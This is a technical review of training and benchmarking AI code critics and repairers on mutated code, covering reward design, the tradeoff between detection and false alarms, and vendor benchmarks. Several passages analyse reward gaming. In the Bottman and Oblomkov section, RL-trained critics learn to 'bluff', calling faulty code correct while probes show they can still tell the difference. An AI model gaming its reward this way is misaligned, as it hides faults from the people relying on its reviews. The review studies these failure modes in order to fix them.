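A mixed dataset therefore makes sense, with rules supplying deletions and small slips, and models supplying changes that depend on the code's meaning. In one mutant, for example, GPT inferred from a variable called `rightBlock` that there must also be a `leftBlock`, and used the wrong one. A general rule that swaps variables could make the same edit, but only as one of many swaps between unrelated variables.

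### What a selection rule should optimise

A tester wants the smallest set of mutants S that can stand in for the full set M:

$$\min |S| \quad\text{such that tests that kill all of } S \text{ also kill all of } M$$

with equivalent mutants left out of both sets. Someone training a critic has a different goal. Let d_R(S) be the share of unseen real faults that the critic finds after training on S, and let a(S) be its rate of false alarms on correct programs. For a budget of n examples and a tolerable false-alarm rate α, the goal is

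$$\max d_R(S) \quad\text{such that } |S| \le n \text{ and } a(S) \le \alpha$$

The budget should include correct programs as well as mutants. The two goals lead to different decisions about the same mutant:

| Mutant | For judging tests | For training a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Every test kills it | Drop it | Keep it if the critic sometimes misses it |
| It fails the same tests as another mutant | Keep one of the two | Keep both if their code looks different |
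| It comes from a very common operator | Keep it if no other mutant subsumes it | Keep a limited number of its kind |
| No test kills it | Write a new test, unless it is equivalent | Leave it out until a valid test kills it |

Finding the best S directly would mean training a new critic for every candidate set, which is far too expensive. A cheaper guide is how often the current critic finds each fault. Suppose it reviews a mutant eight times and finds the fault in a share p of the attempts. If the reward is 1 for finding the fault and 0 for missing it, the variance of the reward is

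$$p(1-p)$$

This is zero when the critic always succeeds or always fails, and largest at p = 0.5. Reinforcement learning methods that compare several attempts at the same problem learn nothing from a mutant if every attempt gets the same reward. A mutant that the critic finds four times out of eight is therefore more useful than one it finds every time. A mutant it never finds may be too hard for now or may be mislabeled, so it is worth checking before discarding.

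Choosing mutants by difficulty alone could fill the dataset with strange faults, or with many versions of the same fault. Limiting each operator's share would help reduce the repetition, and basing the shares on real bugs would help reduce the strangeness. A tester can compare selection rules using mutants alone, but the final choice between two rules for a critic still requires a set of real faults that neither rule has used, because a rule that does well on mutants may simply have selected faults that are unlike real ones.

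## What happens when models are trained on rule-made mutants?

Models trained on rule-made mutants usually get better at the task they were trained on, but the experiments so far don't show whether a critic trained this way finds more real faults. Only one of the experiments below trained a critic on rule-made mutants, and its test set consisted of more mutants. Most of the others trained *repairers*, models that fix faulty code. A repairer is normally given code already known to be faulty, so these experiments provide little evidence about false alarms.

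### A critic that must give a failing input

The closest case is the critic that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on mutants of short Python functions. It must give a failing input whenever it labels a function buggy. The training data came from 545 of the 726 problems with killed mutants, and the other 181 supplied a test set of 337 mutants and 337 correct programs.

The team first trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 1,059 worked examples. This raised the share of faulty programs that the Qwen model labeled buggy from 62% to 66%, and the share of correct programs that it labeled correct from 71% to 80%.

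Reinforcement learning followed. For each program the model gave eight answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards were:

| Answer | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | b | b |
| "Buggy", with an input that fails | r | (impossible) |
| "Buggy", with any other input | 0 | 0 |

The value of b was always 0.3, while r varied between runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

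The answer "correct" earns b even when the program is faulty, in which case Bottman and Oblomkov call the answer a *bluff*. They could have run the hidden tests and withheld b, but they deliberately omitted this check so that every mutant represents a fault that the tests miss.

### When reporting a fault pays

Suppose that, from everything the critic can tell, a program is faulty with probability q. If it is faulty, the critic finds a failing input with probability p. Reporting a fault then earns qpr on average, while "correct" earns b for certain, so reporting pays better when

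$$\frac{pr}{b} > \frac{1}{q}$$

If the critic is certain that the program is faulty, q is 1 and the ratio pr/b has to exceed 1. If it can't tell, q is 1/2 because the dataset is balanced, and the ratio has to exceed 2. At a ratio of 3, reporting a fault is the better choice whenever q is above one third, even for many programs that are probably correct.

For the Qwen model, p was 0.735 at the start of reinforcement learning. With b at 0.3, r must therefore exceed 0.41 for a critic that is sure and 0.82 for one that is guessing.

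The results follow this pattern closely. The table gives the verdicts after 100 training steps, except for Phi at 1.25, which trained for 200.

| pr/b | Qwen: faulty programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: faulty programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
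| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At 0.95, both models learned to call nearly every faulty program correct, and the Qwen model had stopped reporting faults by step 20. At 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The runs at 1.25 are harder to explain. That ratio should be high enough for a critic that recognises faults, but the Qwen model fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps and had only climbed back to 39% by step 100. Bottman and Oblomkov explain the dip by working out which way a single training step moves the critic. To a first approximation, a step makes it report more of the faults when

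$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Here p̃ is much like p, but gives more weight to faulty programs on which the critic is still uncertain. W_t measures the critic's uncertainty over all the faulty programs, and W_o measures it over the correct ones. The coupling s compares how an update on a correct program affects the verdict for a faulty program with how an update on another faulty program affects it.

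If s is 1, training can only push the verdicts on correct and faulty programs in the same direction. If the verdicts also vary equally on both, κ is 1 and the threshold is 2, the same as for a critic that is guessing. In terms of the plain p, the measurements put the starting threshold at about 2.1 for both models. At 1.25, which is below this threshold, the critic first learns to call correct programs correct, and it starts calling faulty ones correct too. Once it calls nearly all the correct programs correct, its eight answers to each of them earn the same reward and produce no more updates. Then κ falls towards 0, the threshold falls towards 1, and the critic starts reporting faults again.

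One run supports this explanation. When the team trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on faulty programs alone, the dip disappeared, although by the end of that run the model classified every correct program as buggy.

### Whether the critic got better

At a ratio of 2, both critics improved a little. Of the inputs they said would fail, the share that did rose from 73% to 80% for Qwen and from 71% to 77% for Phi. Multiplying this share by the share of faulty programs the critic called buggy gives a rough estimate of how often it both noticed a fault and demonstrated it. That estimate rose from 49% to 59% for Qwen and from 46% to 51% for Phi. False alarms stayed about level for Qwen and fell slightly for Phi.

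These gains are modest. They come from one run per setting, and each percentage on the test set has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. The reference programs are public solutions from 2021, so the models may already have been trained on them, which would make the task easier than judging unfamiliar code. The experiment also doesn't test the critics on faults that a programmer or a model made by accident.

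The team also ran the experiment on logic puzzles, where the model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A bluffing model may still be able to tell which statements follow. Before reinforcement learning, the team fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. After ten of the models had collapsed into bluffing, the same classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time. If code critics behave the same way, a critic that reports no faults may do so because it was badly rewarded in training, not because it lacks the information to detect them.

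Checking the model's evidence also helped on the puzzles. Control runs gave a reward of r at random, without checking the evidence, and had the same average reward at the start as the checked runs. Nine pairs of runs started with pr/b below 1. All nine controls collapsed, but five of the checked runs recovered. When only valid evidence is rewarded, p rises during training and can lift pr/b above 1 before the run collapses. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high r and cutting it once p has risen. This worked on the puzzles, but they did not try it on code.

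Training on mutants allows a simpler remedy, because the record shows which programs are faulty. If the critic earns b for answering "correct" only when the program is correct, a bluff earns nothing. This works only for faults that the tests have exposed, because a bluff would still earn b on a faulty program labeled "correct".

### Repairers that change correct code

Training data with a fault in every program can cause the opposite problem. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained repairers on 5,274 faulty programs and no correct ones. The faults come from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), whose pipeline has a language model insert, delete or replace a single line and keeps the result only if it fails the tests. The faults are therefore not rule-made, but each is about the size of a first-order mutant. A program can contain up to four.

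The team compared two rewards. One paid only for passing the tests. The other, PreciseCoder, gave two thirds of its weight to the tests and one third to a score for the edit:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of the inserted faults that the model fixed, and precision is the share of its edited lines that needed editing. Suppose a program has two one-line faults, and the model fixes both but edits five lines. Recall is 1, precision is 2/5 and F₁ is 0.57, so the total reward is about 0.86. A model that fixes both faults by editing only the two faulty lines gets a total reward of 1. The grader checks each fault separately by combining the model's edit for that fault with the known fixes for the others and running the tests. It can do this only because the dataset records every inserted fault.

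The table gives results for 1,205 new faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones. In both cases the prompt asked for a fix with minimal edits.

| Model | Reward | Faulty programs fixed | Lines edited, on average | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| | Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
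| | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | Before training | 41.2% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| | Tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B | Before training | 72.9% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| | Tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

With the tests-only reward, all three models fixed more faulty programs but left fewer correct ones unchanged. Zhan and colleagues describe these unneeded edits as hallucinating bugs. The extra edits were mostly harmless, since the models also broke fewer correct programs than before. A harmless edit matters little when a model is repairing code, but a critic that reported the same imaginary fault would be raising a false alarm.

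The prompt is part of the cause, because asking for a fix implies that something is wrong. When the team told the models to return the code unchanged if it had no bug, every model left more correct programs alone, but the gap remained. The 9B model left 71.0% of correct programs unchanged before training and 51.5% after training with the tests-only reward.

Adding correct programs to the training data worked better. The team added 1,055 and rewarded the model for changing as few lines as possible. Even with the original prompt, the 9B model then left 71.8% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 30.7% after tests-only training on faulty programs, and it broke 7.9%. Its success rate on faulty programs was slightly lower, at 61.3% compared with 63.9%. This seems a worthwhile tradeoff for a critic, and the result is consistent with the run in which Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct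 programs.

PreciseCoder itself learned much of this restraint without any correct code in its training data. To find out why, Zhan and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning. On correct programs, the 9B PreciseCoder model suggested 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 4.7 before training. The more possible bugs it suggested, the more often it left the code unchanged. The team conclude that the model learned to keep testing possible bugs and to return the code unchanged if it rejected them all.

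Some of the model's apparent restraint may instead come from running out of space to reason before it settled on a bug, an explanation that fits the data at least as well. The model used its whole reasoning allowance on 99% of the correct programs, often repeating the same sentences. It left 52% of those programs unchanged, compared with only 14% of the few on which it stopped by itself.

### From one-line faults to real repairs

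PreciseCoder provides more encouraging evidence that training on small faults helps with large ones. Zhan and colleagues tested the repairers on 484 programs with larger faults, some of them in files from full projects. The PreciseCoder models fixed 10 to 13 percentage points more of the programs than the untrained models did, with edits about a third as long. Language models wrote both the small and the large faults, so the test shows whether the training helps with larger faults, but not whether it helps with faults from other sources.

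The team also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub projects. The 9B model resolved 25.9% of them before training, 28.1% after tests-only training and 32.7% after PreciseCoder. The overall gain of 6.8 points is probably more than chance. The 27B model went from 67.9% to 70.8%, which could well be chance. Before some runs, the team applied the correct fix, leaving nothing to repair. In those runs, the 27B model broke 8.9% of the projects after PreciseCoder, compared with 11.0% before training and 13.1% after tests-only training.

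This is good evidence that training on one-line faults can help a model with real ones, at least when it receives a description of the problem. A critic gets no description and has to notice that something is wrong. Missing branches and misread requirements cause the most trouble at that step.

### Which bugs train a better repairer

Neither of these studies compares rule-made faults with other kinds. Yang and colleagues made that comparison, again for models that repair code, using SWE-smith, their generator of bugs in Python projects. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix 1,000 bugs from each of four sources. For each source, they trained a 7B model on step-by-step records of 507 successful fixes, to keep the amount of data equal. They then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified.

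| Source of the bugs | Successful attempts by Claude | Issues resolved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| Model writes a function again from its description | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Model undoes a real change to the project | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| Model adds a bug on request | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

The first three results are practically the same. The difference between 8.6% and 9.2% is three issues out of 500. If each issue is an independent trial, the choice of issues alone gives a result near 9% a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such results a standard error of about 1.8 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a real advantage of one or two points for any of these sources.

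The gap between rule-made bugs and requested ones is 2.9 points, or about 1.8 standard errors, so the requested bugs are likely but not certain to be worse. Their ranges, based on the margins in the table, just overlap (6.8% to 10.4% and 4.2% to 7.2%), which also fits this conclusion.

Requested bugs were also the easiest for Claude to fix, but that probably doesn't explain their poor results. In a separate test of difficulty, Yang and colleagues trained models on four sets of 500 records that ranged from mostly easy to mostly hard. The models resolved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the issues, so harder bugs did not reliably make better training data.

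The variety of projects mattered more. With 700 records of rule-made bugs, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, which ranged from 4 to 100. Mutation rules are a good way to add projects because they work on any project with tests, at almost no cost. The team also made 1,276 rule-made bugs in a single project, SymPy, and trained a specialist model on them. The specialist resolved 21.2% of 22 recent SymPy issues, compared with 13.6% for a general model, a difference of fewer than two issues.

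### Bugs that nobody intended

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue that deliberate bugs are a poor model of real ones. They gave a coding agent a working project and told it to add a feature without breaking anything. Whenever the agent broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same agent to insert bugs on purpose.

The accidental bugs were harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed them in 41% of its attempts, compared with 55% for the agent's deliberate bugs and 66% for the SWE-smith bugs. The accidental bugs were also spread more evenly across types, whereas the SWE-smith bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions.

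To compare them as training data, Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32B repairer on 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from existing datasets. They then trained copies of it on about 1,200 more repairs from a single source. The results on SWE-bench Verified are averages of three runs:

| Extra training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs inserted on purpose by the agent | 49.9% |
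| More SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
| More bugs from reversed real changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs from new features | 51.9% |

Training on the accidental bugs gave the best result, but the lead over the SWE-smith bugs was 1.4 points, or seven issues. In a 14B model, the same extra training lowered the result from 41.1% to 40.4%. The comparison also somewhat favours the accidental bugs, because the model had already trained on SWE-smith bugs and reversed changes, so training on more of them was less useful. But newness can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's deliberate bugs were also new and didn't help.

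These results are weak evidence against mutation rules, because the SWE-smith bugs here were a mixture of rule-made and model-written ones. Both here and in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, asking a model to insert a bug produced the least useful training data. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found model-written mutants closer to real bugs than rule-made ones, but a bug can fail the right tests and still be of little use for training a repair model.

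A serious drawback of accidental bugs for a critic is that the record shows which tests fail, but not which lines are at fault. The change that introduces such a bug touches 4.2 files on average and adds more than 400 lines, most of which implement the new feature.

### Mutated loop invariants

*Learning from Mutants* tests whether the number of mutations matters. The trained models write and repair loop invariants in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. The training method mutates the invariants and leaves the code alone. Here is a simplified example, with the correct invariant and a mutant of it:

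```
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n    // correct
  invariant 0 <= i < n     // mutant: false when i reaches n
```

Each training example contains a program with a mutated invariant and the verifier's error message, and the model has to produce the original invariant. Mutants that still pass the verifier are discarded so that harmless changes aren't mislabeled. The examples came from 1,600 verified programs.

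The researchers also made examples with no invariant. They then tested versions of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on 472 other programs. The model had either one attempt at each method or up to five, with the verifier's messages as feedback.

| Training data | Examples | Programs verified, one attempt | Programs verified, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| First-order mutants | 6,000 | 36.7% | 39.8% |
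| Second-order mutants | 6,000 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Fourth-order mutants | 6,000 | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| Missing invariants | 3,000 | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| All of these | 21,000 | 48.1% | 50.4% |

All the training data helped a great deal. Second-order mutants were significantly better than first-order ones, but fourth-order mutants were not significantly different from second-order ones. *Learning from Mutants* suggests that higher-order mutants may help because they are more like real mistakes, or simply because they force the model to reproduce more of the correct invariant.

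The results for missing invariants favour the simpler explanation. A missing invariant doesn't resemble a subtle mistake, but the model has to write all of it, and half as many of these examples worked as well as the best mutants. If that explanation is right, the advantage of higher-order mutants would not carry over to a critic, which has to find a fault rather than write its replacement.

Mutants did help when combined with the other examples. The model trained on the full mixture beat the one trained only on missing invariants by 3.8 points with one attempt and 4.8 with five, and the second difference was statistically significant. But some of the gain may come from longer training, because training on the mixture took about seven times as many steps. Each version of the model was also trained only once.

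### A test writer rewarded for killing mutants

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge tests with mutants, which is the original purpose of mutants, and use the results as a reward for their model. Given an issue from a real project, the model writes a fix and a test that should distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

During training, a program makes faulty variants of the model's fix with fixed mutation operators, and a separate language model supplies more. To these the team add the model's other attempts at the same issue. Any candidate that passes the project's official tests drops out, and the rest form a set S of known bad fixes. If Kill(T) is the part of S that the new test T detects, the test earns

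$$\frac{|Kill(T)|}{|S|} + 0.5 \times [\,Kill(T) = S\,] + h(T)$$

The middle term is a bonus for detecting every bad fix. The last term is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong fix from the model, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. A test that detects six of eight bad fixes and classifies the model's own fix correctly earns 0.75, and one that detects all eight earns 1.5. Without the penalty for rejecting correct fixes, a test that always failed would earn the maximum reward.

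The team trained the model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 270. For a fair comparison, they ran the model's tests on a fixed set of repairs for each test issue, including wrong repairs that several models had produced naturally. After this stage of training, the model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs, up from 73.0%, and accepted more of the right ones. Training with a reward for correct fixes alone produced only about a third of the gain. The share of issues that the model fixed at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%.

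This fits the coupling effect well, since a model that practised detecting altered fixes became better at detecting natural mistakes. It isn't clean evidence for mutation operators, because S also contains model-written variants and natural failures, either of which could account for the improvement. The tests were also unreliable even after training, as only 41.7% of the repairs that passed them were correct.

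This reward depends on running each test against many versions of the program, so a critic that writes and runs tests could use it almost unchanged, but one that only reads code could not.

### Faults inserted by people

CriticGPT, from 2024, is a useful comparison because McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on both naturally occurring bugs and bugs that contractors had planted. The contractor who planted a bug also compared several critiques of the altered code and knew exactly what they should contain, much as the location of a mutation is known when a script inserts it.

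Training with planted bugs improved the critic's performance on both planted and natural bugs. However, an earlier rater had already noticed the natural bugs, so the comparison leaves out those that people tend to miss.

The same may not be true of mutation operators, because a contractor who reads the task can leave out a requirement or misuse a library function in a way that fits the program, and can keep trying until the bug looks natural.

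None of these experiments trains the same critic on equal numbers of rule-made mutants, model-written bugs and real faults, then compares the results on new real faults and on correct code. Yang and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for repairers, but the margins of error were too wide to separate the three best sources. In 2022, He and colleagues trained small bug detectors first on injected bugs and then on real ones, to correct for the difference between the two. Their detectors looked for three kinds of slip, such as a wrong variable or a wrong operator, so the results don't show how training on mutants affects a critic that must also notice missing code.

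## Can mutants measure how good a critic is?

Mutants can help show which of two critics is better at finding small faults, but they are a poor guide to how many real faults either would find. In the few studies that tested the same models on mutants and real faults, the models did better on mutants. The share of mutants caught also means little on its own, because a critic can catch every mutant by flagging every program as faulty.

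### Counting hits and false alarms

A fair test runs the critic on each mutant and, separately, on the unchanged reference program. For mutant i, let mᵢ be 1 if the critic names the planted fault and 0 if it doesn't. Let fᵢ be 1 if the critic reports any fault in the matching reference program and 0 if it reports none. Over n pairs, the test gives three averages:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum m_i \qquad a = \frac{1}{n}\sum f_i \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum m_i(1-f_i)$$

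The detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a. The pair score, s, is the share of pairs in which the critic names the fault in the mutant and reports nothing in the reference program.

The pair score shows which critics are guessing. The next table counts a bare verdict of "faulty" as a detection. Its last two rows come from the hardware designs that Mahmud used, where the faults were real or hand-written bugs, not mutants.

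| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faulty" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers "faulty" at random, 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |

GPT-4.1 would beat Claude Haiku 5.5 in a test that counted only detections, but it rejected more than half of the correct designs. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59% across the 12 models in the study, while 11 of them had detection rates within a few points of each other.

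Scoring only the verdict also gives critics credit for right answers with wrong reasons. Mahmud had two language models check the explanations behind 1,309 correct verdicts of "buggy", and 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explaining only 41% of them. Each judge also gave higher marks to models from its own developer, by up to 9 percentage points, so a person or a model from another developer should judge a critic's explanations.

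The rule for matching comments to faults can also be too loose. Kumar and colleagues automatically accept a comment if it has a compatible type, such as "bug" or "security", and is within five lines of the fault. Their injected changes had a median length of five lines, so almost any comment of the right type would be close enough.

### How often the code is faulty

Even a good detection rate and a low false-alarm rate don't tell users how far to trust a report. That also depends on π, the share of programs that are faulty. If the critic makes at most one report per program, the share of its reports that are right, called precision, is

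$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

Take a critic that detects 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of correct programs, and give it 1,000 programs:

| | Half are faulty | One in twenty is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 500 | 50 |
| Correct reports | 400 | 40 |
| Correct programs | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

The critic is equally good in both columns. A test set with one reference program per mutant corresponds to the first column, so precision measured on it shouldn't appear in a product description. To reach 80% precision when one program in twenty is faulty, this critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%.

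### Mutation-based consistency testing

An early method for testing language models on mutants shows what can go wrong when false alarms drop out of the score. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a description and a program and asked whether the two matched. The programs came from HumanEval-X, a set of short problems with solutions in six languages. For each language and each of four operators, they drew 100 mutants at random, 2,400 in all. The scores are percentages:

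| Operator | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Change a constant | `10` becomes `9` | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Replace a relational operator | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Delete a statement | One line disappears | 51.3 | 85.2 |

Both models date from 2023, so their detection rates are now only of historical interest. Breaking the results down by operator is still useful because it shows where a critic is weak, and it takes no extra work when rules generate the mutants. For example, GPT-3.5 missed nearly half of the deleted statements and about four fifths of the changed constants.

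The score itself has a flaw. The method tests a model on a program's mutants only if the model has first accepted the original, and it leaves out the originals that the model rejected. In the notation above, the score is

$$\frac{s}{1-a}$$

A critic that answers "faulty" at random 90% of the time accepts only a tenth of the originals, but it scores 0.09/0.1, or 90%, on the mutants of those it accepts. That is about as good as GPT-4's best result.

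When Li and Shin added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 33.0 to 85.2. The example was a faulty program with the answer "doesn't match". It may have made the model better at detecting faults, or only more likely to give that answer. We can't tell which, because Li and Shin don't report how many original programs the model rejected with each prompt. With the example, GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the Rust mutants from two operators. If any of those mutants was equivalent to its original, the perfect score includes a false alarm.

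### Faulty and repaired versions of the same code

Song, Haque and colleagues (2027) use pairs differently in *CIVER*. Their system estimates how likely a language model's complaint about some code is to be true, rather than looking for faults itself. They trained it partly on versions of the code with and without the fault, so that the score for a valid complaint falls once the fault is fixed. They also trained it on unrelated edits, which should leave the score unchanged.

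In the main comparison, CIVER gave the faulty version the higher score in 88% of pairs. It did much worse at comparing complaints across different programs, where its AUROC was 0.67. AUROC, the usual measure for this task, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Two invented programs show how the figures can differ so much:

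| | Score for the faulty version | Score for the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Program B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The faulty version scores higher in both pairs, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But a system with a reporting threshold of 0.5 would flag both versions of A and neither version of B. The AUROC is 0.75 because B's faulty version scores lower than A's repaired one.

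Ranking within pairs is therefore an easier test than real review, where the reviewer has no repaired version to compare. The 88% is also less impressive because a simple classifier in the same study ranked 85% of the pairs correctly and had an AUROC of 0.65. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving 77% in its abstract and between 84% and 89% in its tables.

Showing a critic both versions at once has the same drawback. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct design in 98% of Mahmud's pairs when it saw the two side by side, in either order. When it saw them separately, it judged both correctly in 94%. Some weaker models often changed their choice when the order changed, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 20 of 114 pairs. The pair score avoids these problems because the critic must give a verdict on each version separately.

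Song and colleagues also measured how much false alarms can hurt a coding agent's performance when it acts on them. An agent resolved 61% of 121 issues with no review, 93% with accurate reviews, and 53% with false ones.

### What testers learned about mutation scores

Testers have long faced the similar question of whether a set of tests that kills more mutants also catches more real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) reported encouraging evidence in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* They used Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, with 38 faults that people had found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585. On average, a set caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

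They repeated this on seven small programs with faults that people had planted by hand. The test sets caught 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the planted faults. This seems to be because the people who built that collection had thrown out every fault that 350 or more of their tests caught. Collections of real faults can have a similar bias toward faults that are hard to catch, since the mistakes that programmers notice early never enter a project's history.

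The match on Space is a result from a single program, and it compares averages. The averages can agree even if the test sets that do best on mutants are no better than others on real faults. According to Just and colleagues, a later team repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

Just and colleagues studied the correlation on a much larger scale, using three tools to generate 35,141 sets of tests for their Java programs. For 194 real faults, at least one set caught the fault and at least one missed it. The correlation between mutation score and catching the fault was positive, and usually moderate or strong. To rule out the effect of coverage, they then compared pairs of sets using only the mutants in code that both sets ran. For 182 of the 194 faults, the sets that caught the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores.

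They did not control for the number of tests, though, which varied enormously. One tool's sets averaged 68 tests and another's nearly 48,000. Size alone can produce a correlation. Suppose each test has a 2% chance of killing a particular mutant and, independently, a 1% chance of exposing a particular real fault:

| Tests in the set | Chance of killing the mutant | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
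| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

When test sets of both sizes are considered together, those that kill the mutant are more likely to expose the fault. But among sets of 100 tests, those that kill the mutant are no more likely to expose the fault than those that don't. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis et al., 2018) controlled for test set size and found a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection.

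### Critics that say more

The equivalent of size for a critic is how much it writes. A critic that comments on five random lines of a ten-line function will hit a one-line fault half the time, whether the fault is a mutant or a real mistake. So if critics differ in how many comments they write, their scores on mutants and real faults will be correlated even if none of them understands the code.

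Kumar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They compared five models on 100 injected faults and 50 real changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 186 comments and found 29.3% of the known faults, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 135 comments and found 24.8%. Sonnet's comments were correct more often (55.8% compared with 48.6%). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the smaller model is the better reviewer, but part of its lead may come from making more comments.

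The simplest control is to allow every critic the same number of comments per program, say three, with the most confident first. The limit should apply to separate claims, because one long comment can list half a dozen possible faults and a lenient grader may accept it if any of them is right. Another option is to adjust the critics to the same false-alarm rate and then compare their detection rates.

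### Rankings and absolute rates

Testing critics on mutants can rank them correctly even if it greatly overstates the share of real faults they find. For example, two critics that find 95% and 85% of mutants might find 55% and 45% of real faults. The ranking stays correct as long as real faults are harder to find than mutants by a similar amount for all the critics.

The best evidence on absolute rates is Mahmud's finding that the same models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants in the same designs. Ten of the 12 models missed real bugs more often. The false-alarm rate was nearly the same in both runs (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct designs were identical. Replacing mutants with real faults therefore corrects the detection rate but does not improve the measurement of false alarms.

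Kumar and colleagues also scored the same models on both kinds of fault, although the real changes were much longer and had less reliable labels. The table gives F₁, which combines precision with the share of faults found:

| Model | Injected faults | Rank | Real changes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 1 | 0.066 | 1 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 2 | 0.007 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 3 | 0.050 | 2 |
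| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 4 | 0.008 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 5 | 0.038 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues describe the ranking as stable when they add the real changes to the injected ones. When the two sets are scored separately, the same model comes first on both, but the rankings otherwise differ widely. Their rank correlation is only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the runner-up on injected faults comes last on real ones. With five models and scores this close to zero, some of the difference is probably due to chance. Still, mutants alone are a poor basis for choosing between two critics with similar scores.

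### Benchmarks from companies that sell code review

Several companies that sell AI code review have published benchmarks, some with injected faults and some with real ones. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes one of the larger sets with injected faults. Qodo took 100 changes that open-source projects had accepted, and a language model inserted violations of each project's coding rules along with one to three bugs per change. Including a few existing problems, the set has 580 issues. A comment counts as a hit if it describes the issue accurately and points to the right place. Qodo's own product came first among eight tools, with an F₁ of 60.1%.

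Qodo benefits from that result, and the benchmark's design limits what it can show. Each change contains almost six known issues, far more than reviewers normally see, so a comment is more likely to match one. The benchmark has no unmodified changes on which to measure false alarms. A comment also counts as false if it points to a real problem that Qodo's final check missed.

Using real faults doesn't remove the conflict of interest when vendors benchmark their own tools. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed vendors' benchmarks for DeepSource, which also sells code review and has its own benchmark. Every company that had published a benchmark came first on it. Greptile used 50 changes from five projects, with bugs reconstructed from real fixes, and reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs. When Augment Code, a competitor, ran its own evaluation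 on the same five projects, Greptile's tool scored 45%.

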